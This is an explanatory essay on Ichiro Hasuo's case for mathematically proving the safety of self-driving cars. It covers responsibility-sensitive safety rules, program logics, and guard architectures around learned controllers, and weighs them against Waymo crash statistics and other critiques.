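# Ichiro Hasuo's case for proving the safety of AI-driven systems

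## Why Hasuo thinks tests and accident statistics are not enough

Ichiro Hasuo, a Japanese logician and computer scientist, argues that automated systems, above all self-driving cars, need mathematical proofs of safety as well as road tests and accident counts. He is a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. According to CONFEST's *Ichiro Hasuo*, a 2026 conference biography, he received his doctorate from Radboud University Nijmegen in 2008 and held posts at Kyoto University and the University of Tokyo before joining NII. Much of his research uses category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the relationships between them. In 2016 he became research director of Metamathematics for Systems Design, a project that applies this kind of abstract mathematics to cars and other machines with computers inside. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST)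 funded the project under its ERATO programme. He is also a founder and the chief scientific officer of Imiron, a university startup that sells related tools.

Hasuo (2023) made his case to general readers in *自動運転車の安全性の数学的証明* ("A Mathematical Proof of the Safety of Self-Driving Cars"), an essay in the Japanese science magazine *Kagaku*. Quotations from it are translations.

### Formal verification, models and operating conditions

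Formal verification means proving, in steps a computer can check, that a system meets a stated requirement. Testers run a program on many inputs and look for errors, whereas a proof shows that no permitted input can make the program violate the requirement. The computer check matters because these proofs tend to be long and dull, with many cases, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Hardware designers quickly adopted the method after 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to have a fault in its division circuit.

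A proof about a physical machine also needs a model, a mathematical definition of how the machine behaves. Hasuo illustrates this with a figure showing two theorems. The upper one, from a textbook, has a definition, a statement and a proof. The lower one begins with "Definition: a self-driving car is…??", then states the theorem that a self-driving car is safe, and has "???" where the proof should be.

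Filling in that definition is hard. A self-driving car combines digital control, mechanical parts and neural networks that recognise objects, and the carmaker does not know how some of the components it buys work. Other cars and pedestrians need definitions too, and the complexity of their interactions grows exponentially with their number. Hasuo says this difficulty is why proof came late to automated driving. He builds on responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a method that avoids most of the modelling by proving only that no collision occurs if every car follows certain rules.

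The third idea is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design an automated driving system. NII Today's *Mathematically Verifying the Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), an issue of the institute's magazine about Hasuo's work, gives the example of the Honda Legend, which took over from its driver only in expressway congestion and below 30 km/h. Outside its domain, a car with no human ready to take the wheel must stop safely on its own. Statistics and proofs alike support a claim of safety only under the conditions they cover.

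### What an average can hide

In the *Kagaku* essay, Hasuo starts from the lack of an agreed regulatory standard for what counts as safe enough for a public road. Without one, a carmaker cannot tell how much liability it takes on with each car it sells. Regulators, standards bodies and industry groups are working on the problem, mostly through what Hasuo calls statistical safety assurance, meaning evidence from accident rates, road tests and simulations.

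Hasuo calls the accident rate "a very rough average". Suppose that a car always crashes in the evening at the crossing in front of his house. That situation makes up a tiny part of all driving, so the crashes barely change the overall rate, yet anyone who goes to the crossing in the evening can reproduce the failure. If a share *w* of all miles is driven in some situation, and cars crash there at rate *r*, the situation adds only *w* × *r* to the overall rate. The overall rate can therefore look good even when *r* is very high, as long as *w* is small enough.

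Figures published by the American robotaxi company Waymo can illustrate this point, though Hasuo's essay predates them and does not discuss the company, so the application is not his. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rates imply that Waymo had about 182 injury crashes in all. If one bad crossing had added an injury crash every week for a year, the total would have risen to about 234. Waymo could still have truthfully reported 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, despite the danger to people living beside that crossing.

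But statisticians can look beyond a single average. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and Waymo now does the same for its whole record. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88, compared with an expected 169. That advantage is much smaller, but the count ignores fault and so includes crashes in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put the company's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers overall, but the results varied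 widely by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin.

The Austin figure rests on a small sample because each subdivision of the data leaves fewer miles in each part. Nobody will ever have enough miles to estimate a crash rate for one crossing at dusk. Waymo gives the same reason for pooling crashes from successive versions of its software, so the headline rate doesn't describe any single version.

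The police would notice within days if a car crashed at the same crossing every evening. Hasuo's example is a strong objection to a company that offers its overall crash rate as sufficient evidence of safety, but a much weaker one to a company that investigates each crash and repairs the cause. Even the second company, though, would learn about the crossing only after somebody had crashed there.

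### The freeway ban

Waymo had something close to a repeatable failure in 2026. Koopman, an American specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, reconstructed the early history from the company's recall report in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways once on April 11 and five times on April 19. The company restricted some freeway driving, but they did so seven more times on May 18, and it halted its freeway service the next day. Koopman counts this as the third problem on which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix that did not work. The first two involved flooded roads and stopped school buses.

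The longer fix also failed. Walford (2026), in *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June, updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, starting November 11. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo says the encounters on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

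No one could have predicted any of this from the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The figure also counts only crashes, so it excludes cases where a car drives at speed through a work zone and hits nobody. Both the figure and the ban are consistent with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers on city streets but unreliable around traffic cones on a freeway.

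However, the episode does not clearly favour proof. According to the recall filing that Walford describes, the cars drove between the cones because their software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding some other hazard. A proved rule for work zones, if anyone had written one, might have corrected the wrong priority. It would not have helped a car that failed to recognise the zone, because the rule applies only once the car has recognised one. The fault came to light through experience on the road, from incident reports and a widely shared video.

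### Endless traffic, and a search for the worst of it

Testing is the other main form of statistical assurance. Engineers choose a set of scenarios and check, usually in cheap computer simulation, that the car has no accidents in them. Hasuo finds the choice of scenarios difficult because road layouts, weather and the behaviour of other cars and pedestrians vary endlessly. He observes that much of the current work on safety standards is about this choice. Hiroaki Takada, who researches embedded software at Nagoya University, agrees in an interview with NII Today that even simulation cannot cover everything.

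Testing can cope with the endless variety of driving situations if the car behaves similarly in similar ones, because one well-chosen test can then stand for many. A narrow ODD also removes much of the variety. But a car that relies on neural networks may not behave similarly in similar situations, because a small change in an image can change what a network recognises in it.

Although Hasuo thinks tests are not enough, his own ERATO project developed better ways of testing, in work that Takada credits to Fuyuki Ishikawa, also of NII. The technique, search-based testing, treats the choice of scenarios as an optimisation problem. A program generates a batch of simulated traffic situations, runs the driving software in each and scores the results, for instance by how close the cars came to one another. It then combines and alters the most dangerous situations to make a new batch, and repeats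 the process. The project announced a method for detecting dangerous motion in route-planning programs in March 2020 and two further tools for finding revealing simulations in 2021. JST's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology* lists the extraction of "complex hazardous driving conditions" by simulation among the project's results.

Unlike a proof, a search of this kind only has to run the car's software, so it can be used on a black box that nobody could define mathematically. But when the search finds nothing, an engineer cannot tell from that result alone whether the software has no dangerous behaviour in the simulated world or the search missed it.

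### How much evidence, and evidence of what?

Both complaints stem from a more general one about statistical assurance, which is empirical. As Hasuo roughly puts it, people try a system a certain amount, find it safe, and conclude that it will stay safe. He says it is not simple to decide how much trying is enough.

If serious events occur at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance drops below 5% once *rn* passes 3, so *n* miles without an event support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below 3/*n*. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive some 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and more if it had one. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The formula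 also applies only if *r* stays constant, but the company keeps changing its software and moving into new cities.

No formula can determine what value of *r* a society ought to accept. Waymo says its crash data are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It leaves that to its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it prepares before it releases a system. Hasuo is right that statistics leave this question open, but a proof does too, because people still have to decide whether they are willing to rely on the theorem's conditions.

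Hasuo's last complaint is that neither accident rates nor tests let anyone fully pursue the question "why is it safe?" Society often does without an answer. For example, doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. This is harder to justify for cars, because their makers alter them every few weeks. Patients take the same pill that was tested, but last year's crash rate partly reflects software that is no longer on the road. An engineer who knows why the old version was safe can check whether that reason still holds after the update.

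Hasuo argues that proof answers both complaints. Unlike statistics, which are inductive, a proof is deductive, so its conclusion does not depend on how many miles anyone has driven. Its steps also explain in detail why the conclusion holds. Early in the essay he calls the correctness of a proof "absolute". By the last page he describes such a proof more modestly, and better, as less an eternal truth than a precise record of which assumptions the argument used and how.

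A proof that a car can always brake in time assumes that its sensors report distance accurately and that its tyres have enough grip. If fog disrupts the sensors or ice reduces the grip, the car may crash even though the theorem is still true. Accident statistics include such crashes because they come from real cars, and they also include crashes caused by failures that nobody considered when writing the proof's assumptions.

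## What is proved: no collision if every car keeps the rules

Hasuo began his research project in 2016 expecting category theory to yield one general method for proving many kinds of system free of bugs. Around 2018, he recalls in a Japanese article on the industrial uses of mathematical logic, he realised with alarm that he could not start the proof without a definition of a self-driving car. Logicians who study ordinary software rarely have this problem, because the text of a program already describes exactly what the computer will do. Cars, aircraft and chemical plants have no such text. Modern AI poses the same difficulty, because the nearest thing it has to a definition is a huge matrix of numbers learned from noisy data, and it is very hard to draw conclusions about safety from that matrix.

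Hasuo found a way around the problem while working with the carmaker Mazda. His approach builds on RSS, which three machine-learning specialists at Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company, proposed in 2017.

### A theorem in two parts

RSS leaves the inside of the car out of the proof. It gives each car rules about its outward behaviour instead, and splits the claim that no collision occurs into two statements:

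- **Conditional safety lemma:** if every car keeps the RSS rules, no collision occurs.
- **Rule-compliance assumption:** every car keeps the RSS rules.

The lemma and the assumption together imply that no collision occurs, but the mathematicians prove only the lemma. In the *Kagaku* essay, Hasuo concedes that this split is logically trivial and may sound like an easy escape that leaves everything difficult to the assumption. It would be one if the only rule were "never hit another car", because the lemma would then be true but worthless. Hasuo argues that RSS rules are simple enough to support a proof and concrete enough for a regulator to demand. Anyone can check from outside the car whether it keeps them, using measurable quantities such as position and speed.

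Each RSS rule pairs an RSS condition, which the car should maintain, with a proper response, which is a manoeuvre to perform when the condition is about to fail. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the method, requires that a car will not collide if it starts the proper response while the condition is true. A car complies with a list of rules if, at every moment, either the condition of some rule is true or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition was true. Collisions are impossible in both cases, so the question of whether a car will collide reduces to checking whether it complies now.

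The proofs still need assumptions about other road users, since a car cannot avoid a collision if its neighbours close in from every side. Hasuo derives these assumptions from five informal principles in the Mobileye paper, including "Don't cut in recklessly".

Hasuo considers deciding what to leave out of a model part of the mathematics. He writes that more detail does not always make a model better, because it has to be simple enough to analyse and still matter to society. He thinks mathematicians must do this untidy work themselves, and once turned down a job candidate who offered to solve applied problems if somebody first translated them into the language of operator algebras. Hasuo returned to the subject on 20 May 2026 in "Cutting out FM Angles from the Jungle of Automated Driving", a keynote at the formal methods conference FM 2026. He also lists a 2026 talk at a mentoring workshop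 for logicians, "Finding Mathematical Problems in the Jungle of Automated Driving".

The CONFEST biography lists "model-less" formal methods among Hasuo's interests. RSS does use a very small model, in which cars have positions, speeds and limits on how fast they can accelerate and brake.

### One car following another

The simplest RSS rule concerns two cars in one lane. The front car may brake hard at any moment, and the rear car must be able to stop without hitting it. The RSS condition requires the gap between them to be larger than

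max(0, v_r·ρ + a_max·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

where:

- v_r and v_f are the current speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the longest time the rear car may take to start braking;
- a_max is the rear car's greatest acceleration;
- b_min is the rate at which the rear car will brake, which Hasuo takes to be its hardest comfortable braking;
- b_max is the front car's hardest emergency braking.

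The proper response is to brake at b_min after a delay of no more than ρ.

The proof covers the worst case. During the response time the rear car accelerates as hard as it can, so it travels v_r·ρ + a_max·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a_max·ρ. It then brakes to a halt over the distance given by the third term. Meanwhile the front car brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max), which the formula subtracts because the front car moves that much further ahead.

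That settles where the cars end up, but they might still touch on the way. Hasuo compares their speeds over time and finds four possible patterns. In each, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. This step depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. The whole argument uses little more than school physics.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m before it starts to brake and about 120.1 m while braking. The front car needs 56.25 m to stop. The rear car must therefore keep a gap of about 79.1 m. With a response time of 0.3 s, a value Hasuo gives as an example, the required gap is about 69.9 m.

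### When the braking limits are wrong

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it can stop in 45 m, and the rear car needs a gap of about 90.4 m. A rear car that kept a gap of 79.1 m and then braked at 4 m/s² would hit the stationary car at about 34 km/h, even though it had followed its rule exactly. The theorem would still be true, because one of its assumptions is that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s².

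This is a serious objection to RSS, because braking limits vary with tyres, load, slope and road surface, and the rear car cannot look up the limits of the car in front. The formula also treats each car's limit as a constant, so it cannot describe a car that moves from dry asphalt onto ice while braking.

Hasuo says the values follow from "traffic laws, regional customs, vehicle specs, etc." He also excludes freak events, such as a comet stopping the front car faster than any brakes could, because nobody would then blame the car behind. It is reasonable to exclude comets for this reason, but not cars with unusually good brakes, which are part of ordinary traffic.

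A better reply is that b_min in the formula stands for comfortable braking, so most cars can brake harder in an emergency. In the example, the rear car would avoid the crash by braking at just over 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. So on a dry road, a moderate mistake about the front car does little harm.

A slippery road removes that reserve. If both cars can brake only half as hard, at 2 and 4 m/s², the required gap grows to 143 m. An engineer could try to cover every case by setting b_min to 2 and b_max to 10, but the car would have to stay about 210 m behind the one in front. That is seven seconds of driving, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. In practice the limits have to change with the conditions, which the car has to detect. Hasuo's introduction lists as further research both rules adapted to different roads and regions and rules that tolerate sensor errors. Choosing the limits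 also requires measuring real brakes on real roads, so the proof depends on some of the same empirical evidence that Hasuo considers insufficient on its own.

The summary on an NII poster by Hasuo and colleagues leaves out these conditions. In translation, it describes the team's result as a rigorous proof "that accidents never happen" and adds that mathematical proofs have no exceptions. The theorem on the same poster is much narrower: as long as a car keeps the stated rule, no collision occurs for which that car is responsible. A proved theorem has no exceptions, but the summary wrongly extends this to what happens on roads. Hasuo's introduction to RSS is more accurate, since it calls a world with zero traffic accidents an unrealistic expectation.

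### Proofs that a computer can check

The Mobileye researchers applied their method only to simple situations such as car-following, where a proof on paper is manageable. A manoeuvre across several lanes involves many more cases, so Hasuo's team turned to Hoare logic, a standard system for proving programs correct. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple {A} c {B}, means that if condition A is true before program c runs, condition B will be true when c finishes.

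The *Kagaku* essay gives a small example:

{x ≤ 3} y := x; y := y − 1 {y ≤ 2}

The program copies x into y and then subtracts 1 from y. To prove the triple, Hasuo works backwards from y ≤ 2. For this to be true after the subtraction, y − 1 ≤ 2 must be true before it. A computer can find this condition by replacing y with y − 1. For y − 1 ≤ 2 to be true after the copying, x − 1 ≤ 2, or x ≤ 3, must be true before it. Another rule joins the steps by letting the computer conclude {A} c; d {C} from {A} c {B} and {B} d {C}. The computer only has to check that the same B appears in both.

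A proof about driving needs more than Hoare logic, whose programs do not include continuous physical motion and whose triples describe only the end of a run. A car could hit another on the way and still satisfy B by stopping in the right place. The team's differential Floyd-Hoare logic (dFHL) adds differential equations to describe the motion, and a safety condition S. As Eberhart, Dubut, Haydon and Hasuo explain in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), its statements have four parts, {A} c {B} : S, and mean that if A is true at the start, then c finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For an RSS rule, A is the RSS condition, c is the proper response and S is the condition that no collision occurs. B is new to RSS rules and lets a rule guarantee that the car reaches a goal.

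Instead of solving the differential equations, an engineer using dFHL can find a condition that stays true throughout the motion once it is true, and a quantity that keeps changing in one direction until the manoeuvre must end. In his workshop slides *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2023), Hasuo says that dFHL is in theory not very different from dL, a logic developed by the computer scientist André Platzer. Hasuo's team simplified the approach to help the engineers who write the proofs, but their larger contribution is a method for using it on complicated traffic.

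### Stopping on the shoulder

*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS to goal-aware RSS (GA-RSS). Its main example is an emergency stop, in which a self-driving car in the passing lane of an expressway, with three other cars nearby, has to cross the slow lane and stop at a particular point on the shoulder. A car that leaves its ODD on an expressway needs this manoeuvre because stopping in its lane is not good enough.

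A car that only avoids collisions can fail to reach its destination. *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a press release from the National Institute of Informatics, describes a car that follows the original RSS rules and keeps its distance from other vehicles, but never reaches the shoulder because they are in the way. It needs a plan, such as accelerating to merge in front of the car beside it or braking to merge behind. If it accelerates too much, it may overshoot the stopping point.

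The team divides the manoeuvre into four sub-scenarios: prepare to change lane, change lane, move onto the shoulder, and stop there. It then derives the conditions backwards, as in the example with x and y. To stop at the right point, the car must already be on the shoulder with enough room to brake. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so the third sub-scenario must end with the car on the shoulder and at least 50 m from the stopping point. The team then works out what must be true before the car moves onto the shoulder, and continues backwards to a condition for the car in the passing lane. The car must also keep a safe distance from the cars around it throughout.

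Hasuo shows that the two plans have different requirements. To merge in front, the car must first match the speed of the vehicle ahead in the slow lane and have enough distance from the vehicles on either side of the gap. To merge behind, it slows down and lets the other vehicle pass. Each plan has several versions, each with its own starting condition. The finished RSS condition is met when at least one of these starting conditions is true, and the proper response is to carry out the matching plan. The car can drive freely while it still has a way to reach the shoulder, but it must take the last available way before it closes.

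Hasuo explains that a car is certain to merge only if other cars keep a strong rule. If they keep only a weaker one, the car can still avoid a crash but may not manage to merge.

The team tested its rule by comparing an ordinary controller with the same controller under the original RSS rule and under the goal-aware rule. Hasuo's slides describe two of the runs:

| | No RSS rule | Original RSS rule | Goal-aware rule |
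|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Cut in dangerously | Did not reach the shoulder | Braked, merged behind and stopped on the shoulder |
| Second run | Reached the shoulder safely but slowly | Reached the shoulder safely but slowly | Accelerated, merged in front and reached the shoulder sooner |

Hasuo and colleagues conclude that GA-RSS is effective at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal. The second run is more surprising, because the proof let the car drive less cautiously. The controller could safely overtake because the proof guaranteed that the car could still stop in time. But two runs in the scenario the team wrote the rule for cannot show how often the rule would help in ordinary traffic.

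### Hundreds of scenarios

A rule for stopping on the shoulder does not help a car at a crossroads. Haydon, Hasuo and their colleagues extended the method to junctions in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023). Many other situations need their own rules. Hasuo estimates that there are probably hundreds, whether a vehicle drives a fixed route or on expressways, according to NII Today.

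Hasuo estimates that each scenario takes about one person-month of work. At that rate, 300 scenarios would take 25 person-years, which is not much for the car industry. The total would be higher for cars sold in several countries, because different traffic laws and customs require different rules. Hasuo's plan runs to 2035, and cars would gain permission to drive themselves in more conditions as the collection grows. His team is also looking for ways to automate rule writing.

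Hasuo criticises testing partly because it is hard to say which scenarios are enough, and his own method has a similar problem. A proved rule covers far more than a test, since the car-following rule holds for every combination of speeds and distances that satisfies its condition. But somebody still has to decide which scenarios need rules, and a proof about one scenario cannot reveal that another is missing. Hasuo accepts that the path to a complete set "might seem endless", but he thinks the effort is worthwhile because a proved rule stays proved and people can use it for decades. They can keep using it as long as traffic satisfies its assumptions. If carmakers start selling cars that brake harder than the assumed limit, engineers will have to recalculate the safe distance, even though the old theorem is still correct.

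## How a learned controller is kept within proved limits

The conditional safety lemma protects people only if real cars follow the rules. Engineers have the most influence over the car they are building, but its controller may have learned to drive from data. Hasuo points out that a huge matrix of learned weights is a poor starting point for a safety proof.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular program-testing library Hypothesis, gives two practical reasons in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a very small model can have a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers when they calculate, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the system that runs.

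Hasuo's approach is to prove the safety of a guard around the learned controller rather than of the controller itself. In his 2023 workshop slides, he writes that engineers can add the guard to any self-driving car's existing controller, and he lists machine learning as one way such a controller might work.

### Two controllers and a switch

The guard is a safety architecture. Hasuo notes in the *Kagaku* essay that engineers already use this type of design widely in cars and aircraft. An advanced controller drives most of the time and aims for a quick, comfortable ride as well as a safe one. A decision module keeps checking the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, the module switches control to a baseline controller, which carries out the proper response. The advanced controller regains control once there is enough room.

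The baseline controller could not drive the car alone. If it could only brake, for example, the car would not reach its destination. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* that a proper response may suit only critical moments, or may not cover every driving situation.

The advanced controller can be a black box because the proof does not depend on how it chooses its actions. While it drives, the RSS condition is true, so a gap remains between the cars. The condition is also true at the moment of the switch, so the lemma covers the braking that follows. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* turns this argument into a theorem that requires no safety guarantee from the advanced controller. The proof still needs limits on how quickly the car's situation can change. In the paper's main example, the car cannot skip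 a lane.

### A third of a second on the expressway

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 85 m apart. With the same braking limits as in the earlier example, the rear car needs a gap of 79.1 m. Its learned controller then makes it accelerate at 2 m/s² for no good reason, while the front car keeps its speed. The decision module checks the gap ten times a second.

| Time (s) | Rear car's speed (m/s) | Actual gap (m) | Required gap (m) |
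|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| 0.2 | 30.4 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.3 | 30.6 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| 0.4 | 30.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 |

The actual gap has hardly changed, but the required gap grows quickly because a faster car takes longer to stop. At 0.3 seconds the module calculates that the condition would fail by the next check, so it switches to the baseline controller. Even if the front car brakes at its limit of 8 m/s² at that instant and the rear car takes the full half-second to respond, the rear car stops about 0.8 m behind it.

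If the front car does not brake, the intervention can be as short as half a second. Braking at 4 m/s² for that long reduces the required gap to about 68 m, and the learned controller can drive again. Hasuo's team uses two margins to keep control from switching rapidly between the two controllers. The baseline controller takes over when the smaller margin runs out, and returns control only after restoring the larger one.

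### Timing and hardware

In the team's logic, the switch happens at the exact instant a condition fails. A real computer checks only at intervals, and the car can speed up between checks. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa worked out how this affects a car that has to stop at a given point. Hasuo is not an author, but his ERATO project helped fund the work.

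Event-B is a method for building a model in layers and proving that each detailed layer agrees with the simpler one above it. The top layer requires only that the car can still stop in time after every control cycle. The second adds the two controllers and the decision module, and the third specifies how long the baseline controller cruises and brakes. While trying to prove the second layer, the researchers found the switching rule, which lets the advanced controller stay in control only if the car could still stop in time after two more cycles of full acceleration.

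The car in the earlier shoulder example needed 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², the module has to switch when about 56 m remain. The rule needs only that extra 6 m to be sound, but the proofs took a lot of work. The software's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly, so Kobayashi and colleagues had to complete every proof manually.

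The proof also assumes that the baseline controller's program matches the one in the theorem, and that the brakes respond correctly to its commands. Rounding errors matter much less here than in a large neural network, because a small safety margin can cover a tiny error in a distance. A computer failure is more serious. Takada, the embedded-software researcher, asks in NII Today what happens if the driving system fails on an expressway. Stopping suddenly could cause a rear-end collision, so some working part of the car has to bring it safely to the roadside. If the guard runs on the same computer as the learned controller, one fault can disable both.

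### When other drivers change speed

The goal-aware rule for stopping on the shoulder assumes that the three nearby cars keep a constant speed, which human drivers seldom do for long. The team therefore uses graceful degradation, which means falling back to a weaker guarantee when the assumptions behind a stronger one fail. The car has two baseline controllers, one that follows the goal-aware rule and one that follows the original RSS rule, which only avoids collisions.

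The team proves a separate guarantee for each case:

- **If the other cars keep their speed,** the car avoids collisions and stops at the chosen point on the shoulder.
- **If the other cars change speed,** the car still avoids collisions but may not reach the shoulder. The other cars must stay within the legal speed range and must not run into it from behind.

Eberhart and colleagues describe a scenario in which the other cars also stay in their lanes, so neither guarantee covers a driver who swerves across without warning.

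To prove these results, the team extended dFHL. A statement in the new logic has the form A : [P] α [Q] : G, where P, α and Q are the starting condition, program and final condition, as in dFHL. Two conditions replace dFHL's single safety condition. A describes what the other cars must do throughout, and G describes what the guarded car then achieves throughout. The logic can also express "run this program as long as C is true, then run that one". The difficult part of such a proof is showing that the first program, whenever it is interrupted, leaves the car in a state from which the second can start safely. Once the team has shown this, it can combine the existing proofs of the two rules.

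The proof for the complete design, including the advanced controller, is slightly weaker. It shows that the car will be at its goal if the manoeuvre ends, but not that the manoeuvre must end, because control could pass back and forth between the two controllers forever. The paper offers two general remedies. Engineers can limit the number of switches, or they can set a minimum time for each intervention and an overall deadline. Once the limit is reached or the deadline passes, the baseline controller keeps control of the car.

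### Testing the guard with Mazda's planner

Mazda supplied the advanced controller for the team's simulations, a research prototype that generates many short candidate paths at each step and chooses the best one using a scoring formula. NII Today describes the collaboration as an investigation of how to switch between a "normal" controller, which makes full use of the car's performance, and a "safety" controller.

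In one run, the self-driving car started in the passing lane at 14 m/s, 180 m before its stopping point. In the slow lane, one car was almost beside it and another was 30 m ahead. A third car was 90 m ahead in the passing lane. All three were travelling at 10 m/s. The goal-aware controller soon took over and accelerated to merge between the two cars in the slow lane. The front car then braked at 3 m/s² for half a second, which broke the constant-speed assumption, so the collision-avoiding controller took over and braked. The goal-aware controller then resumed control and found that its original plan was still safe, and the car reached the shoulder.

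In a second run, the stopping point was only 120 m away and the same car braked for two seconds, slowing from 10 to 4 m/s. Merging in front of the neighbouring car was no longer safe, so the goal-aware controller chose to brake and merge behind it, and the controlled car again stopped where it should.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* reports no collisions in its simulations, and the car reached its stopping point whenever the other cars did not brake. The two runs that the team picked as notable cases show that the guard can recover from a broken assumption, but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

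The simulations are also weak evidence about learned controllers, because the paper describes Mazda's planner as sampling-based, not learned. The safety proof would apply equally to a learned controller, but finding out how often the guard would have to interrupt one would require tests with such a controller. The simulations also do not show that Mazda uses the guard in cars it sells, since the prototype is unrelated to the company's products.

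### The guard relies on learned perception

The decision module needs the positions and speeds of the other cars. In most self-driving cars, that information comes partly from neural networks, which are as hard to verify as a learned controller. If the network fails to detect a stationary lorry, the module has no gap to check, and the learned controller may drive into the lorry. This is the most serious objection to the guard, because a single perception error can make both the learned controller and the guard act wrongly.

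Kobayashi and colleagues suggest a partial solution, though they leave it out of their proofs. Engineers can assume a maximum measurement error and add a safety margin to cover it. If the sensors in the expressway example can overstate the gap by up to 3 m and the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s, the required gap rises from 79.1 m to about 85.8 m. This works well for a slightly inaccurate distance, but no reasonable margin can cover a lorry that the network has missed.

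Other researchers are trying to make such failures rarer. Ishikawa, who co-authored the Event-B model, also works on a separate project, Engineerable AI. He tells NII Today that NII, Kyushu University and Fujitsu are looking for the few parameters, among millions, that cause a network's dangerous mistakes, so that they can correct those mistakes without spoiling answers that were already right. Trapp (2025) shows a different approach in slides on safety engineering, where a second system checks the output of a learned person detector by looking for body parts.

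Both approaches could make perception more reliable, but neither proves that the car will notice everything. Engineers still have to use tests and road data to estimate how often perception fails. Because of the guard, those tests no longer have to show that every decision of the learned controller is safe, but they must still show that the car measures positions and speeds accurately enough.

### The price of caution

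A guard designed for the worst case can also make a car unpleasant to ride in. Trapp argues that a human driver estimates what others intend, and prefers driving smoothly to always keeping the worst-case distance. A conservative safety monitor does not allow this. The two-second rule gives a gap of 60 m at 30 m/s, so a guard that requires 79.1 m would start braking where many careful drivers would see no danger.

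Hasuo's slides show a simulated run in which the goal-aware rule let the car merge in front, and beside it he asks who says that safe self-driving cars are "conservative and boring". The example is a good answer for merging, but it helps less in ordinary car-following, where the braking limits determine the distance.

Engineers can shorten that distance by letting the baseline controller brake harder. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls from 79.1 m to about 39 m. Passengers then get a more natural following distance but a rougher stop when the guard intervenes. The car also has less braking power in reserve if the engineers have misjudged the car in front.

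### Tasks without a safe distance

The guard works only if a computer can detect when danger is near and a safe action is still available at that moment. In car-following, the computer can compare two distances and the car can brake. Other uses of AI may not meet one or both of these conditions.

Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that the DNA they produce is safe for people. Switching off such a machine is easy, but nobody can write down a condition that identifies all dangerous DNA. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that writing one would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A chatbot that gives medical advice lacks both a condition to check and a safe action, because no formula measures the harm in a sentence and refusing to answer can hurt someone who urgently needs help.

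The talk does not mention Hasuo and criticizes much more ambitious plans to prove advanced AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about unmanageable weights does not apply to Hasuo's method, which leaves the weights out of the proof. A second complaint does apply, which is that if a proof relies on a model of the world, somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. For a car, this means checking braking limits and sensor errors, which is laborious but possible. A general-purpose AI system would need a model of everything its answers might affect.

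The method could more plausibly spread to other machines that move. Hasuo's team says the robotics and drone industries have already shown interest in its work. At the end of the *Kagaku* essay, Hasuo hopes researchers will find similarly practical assumptions in other fields, but he does not suggest what the equivalent of a safe distance would be there. He also predicts that proofs will become more important as a framework for discussing how to keep AI under human control.

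## Responsibility, explanation and public acceptance

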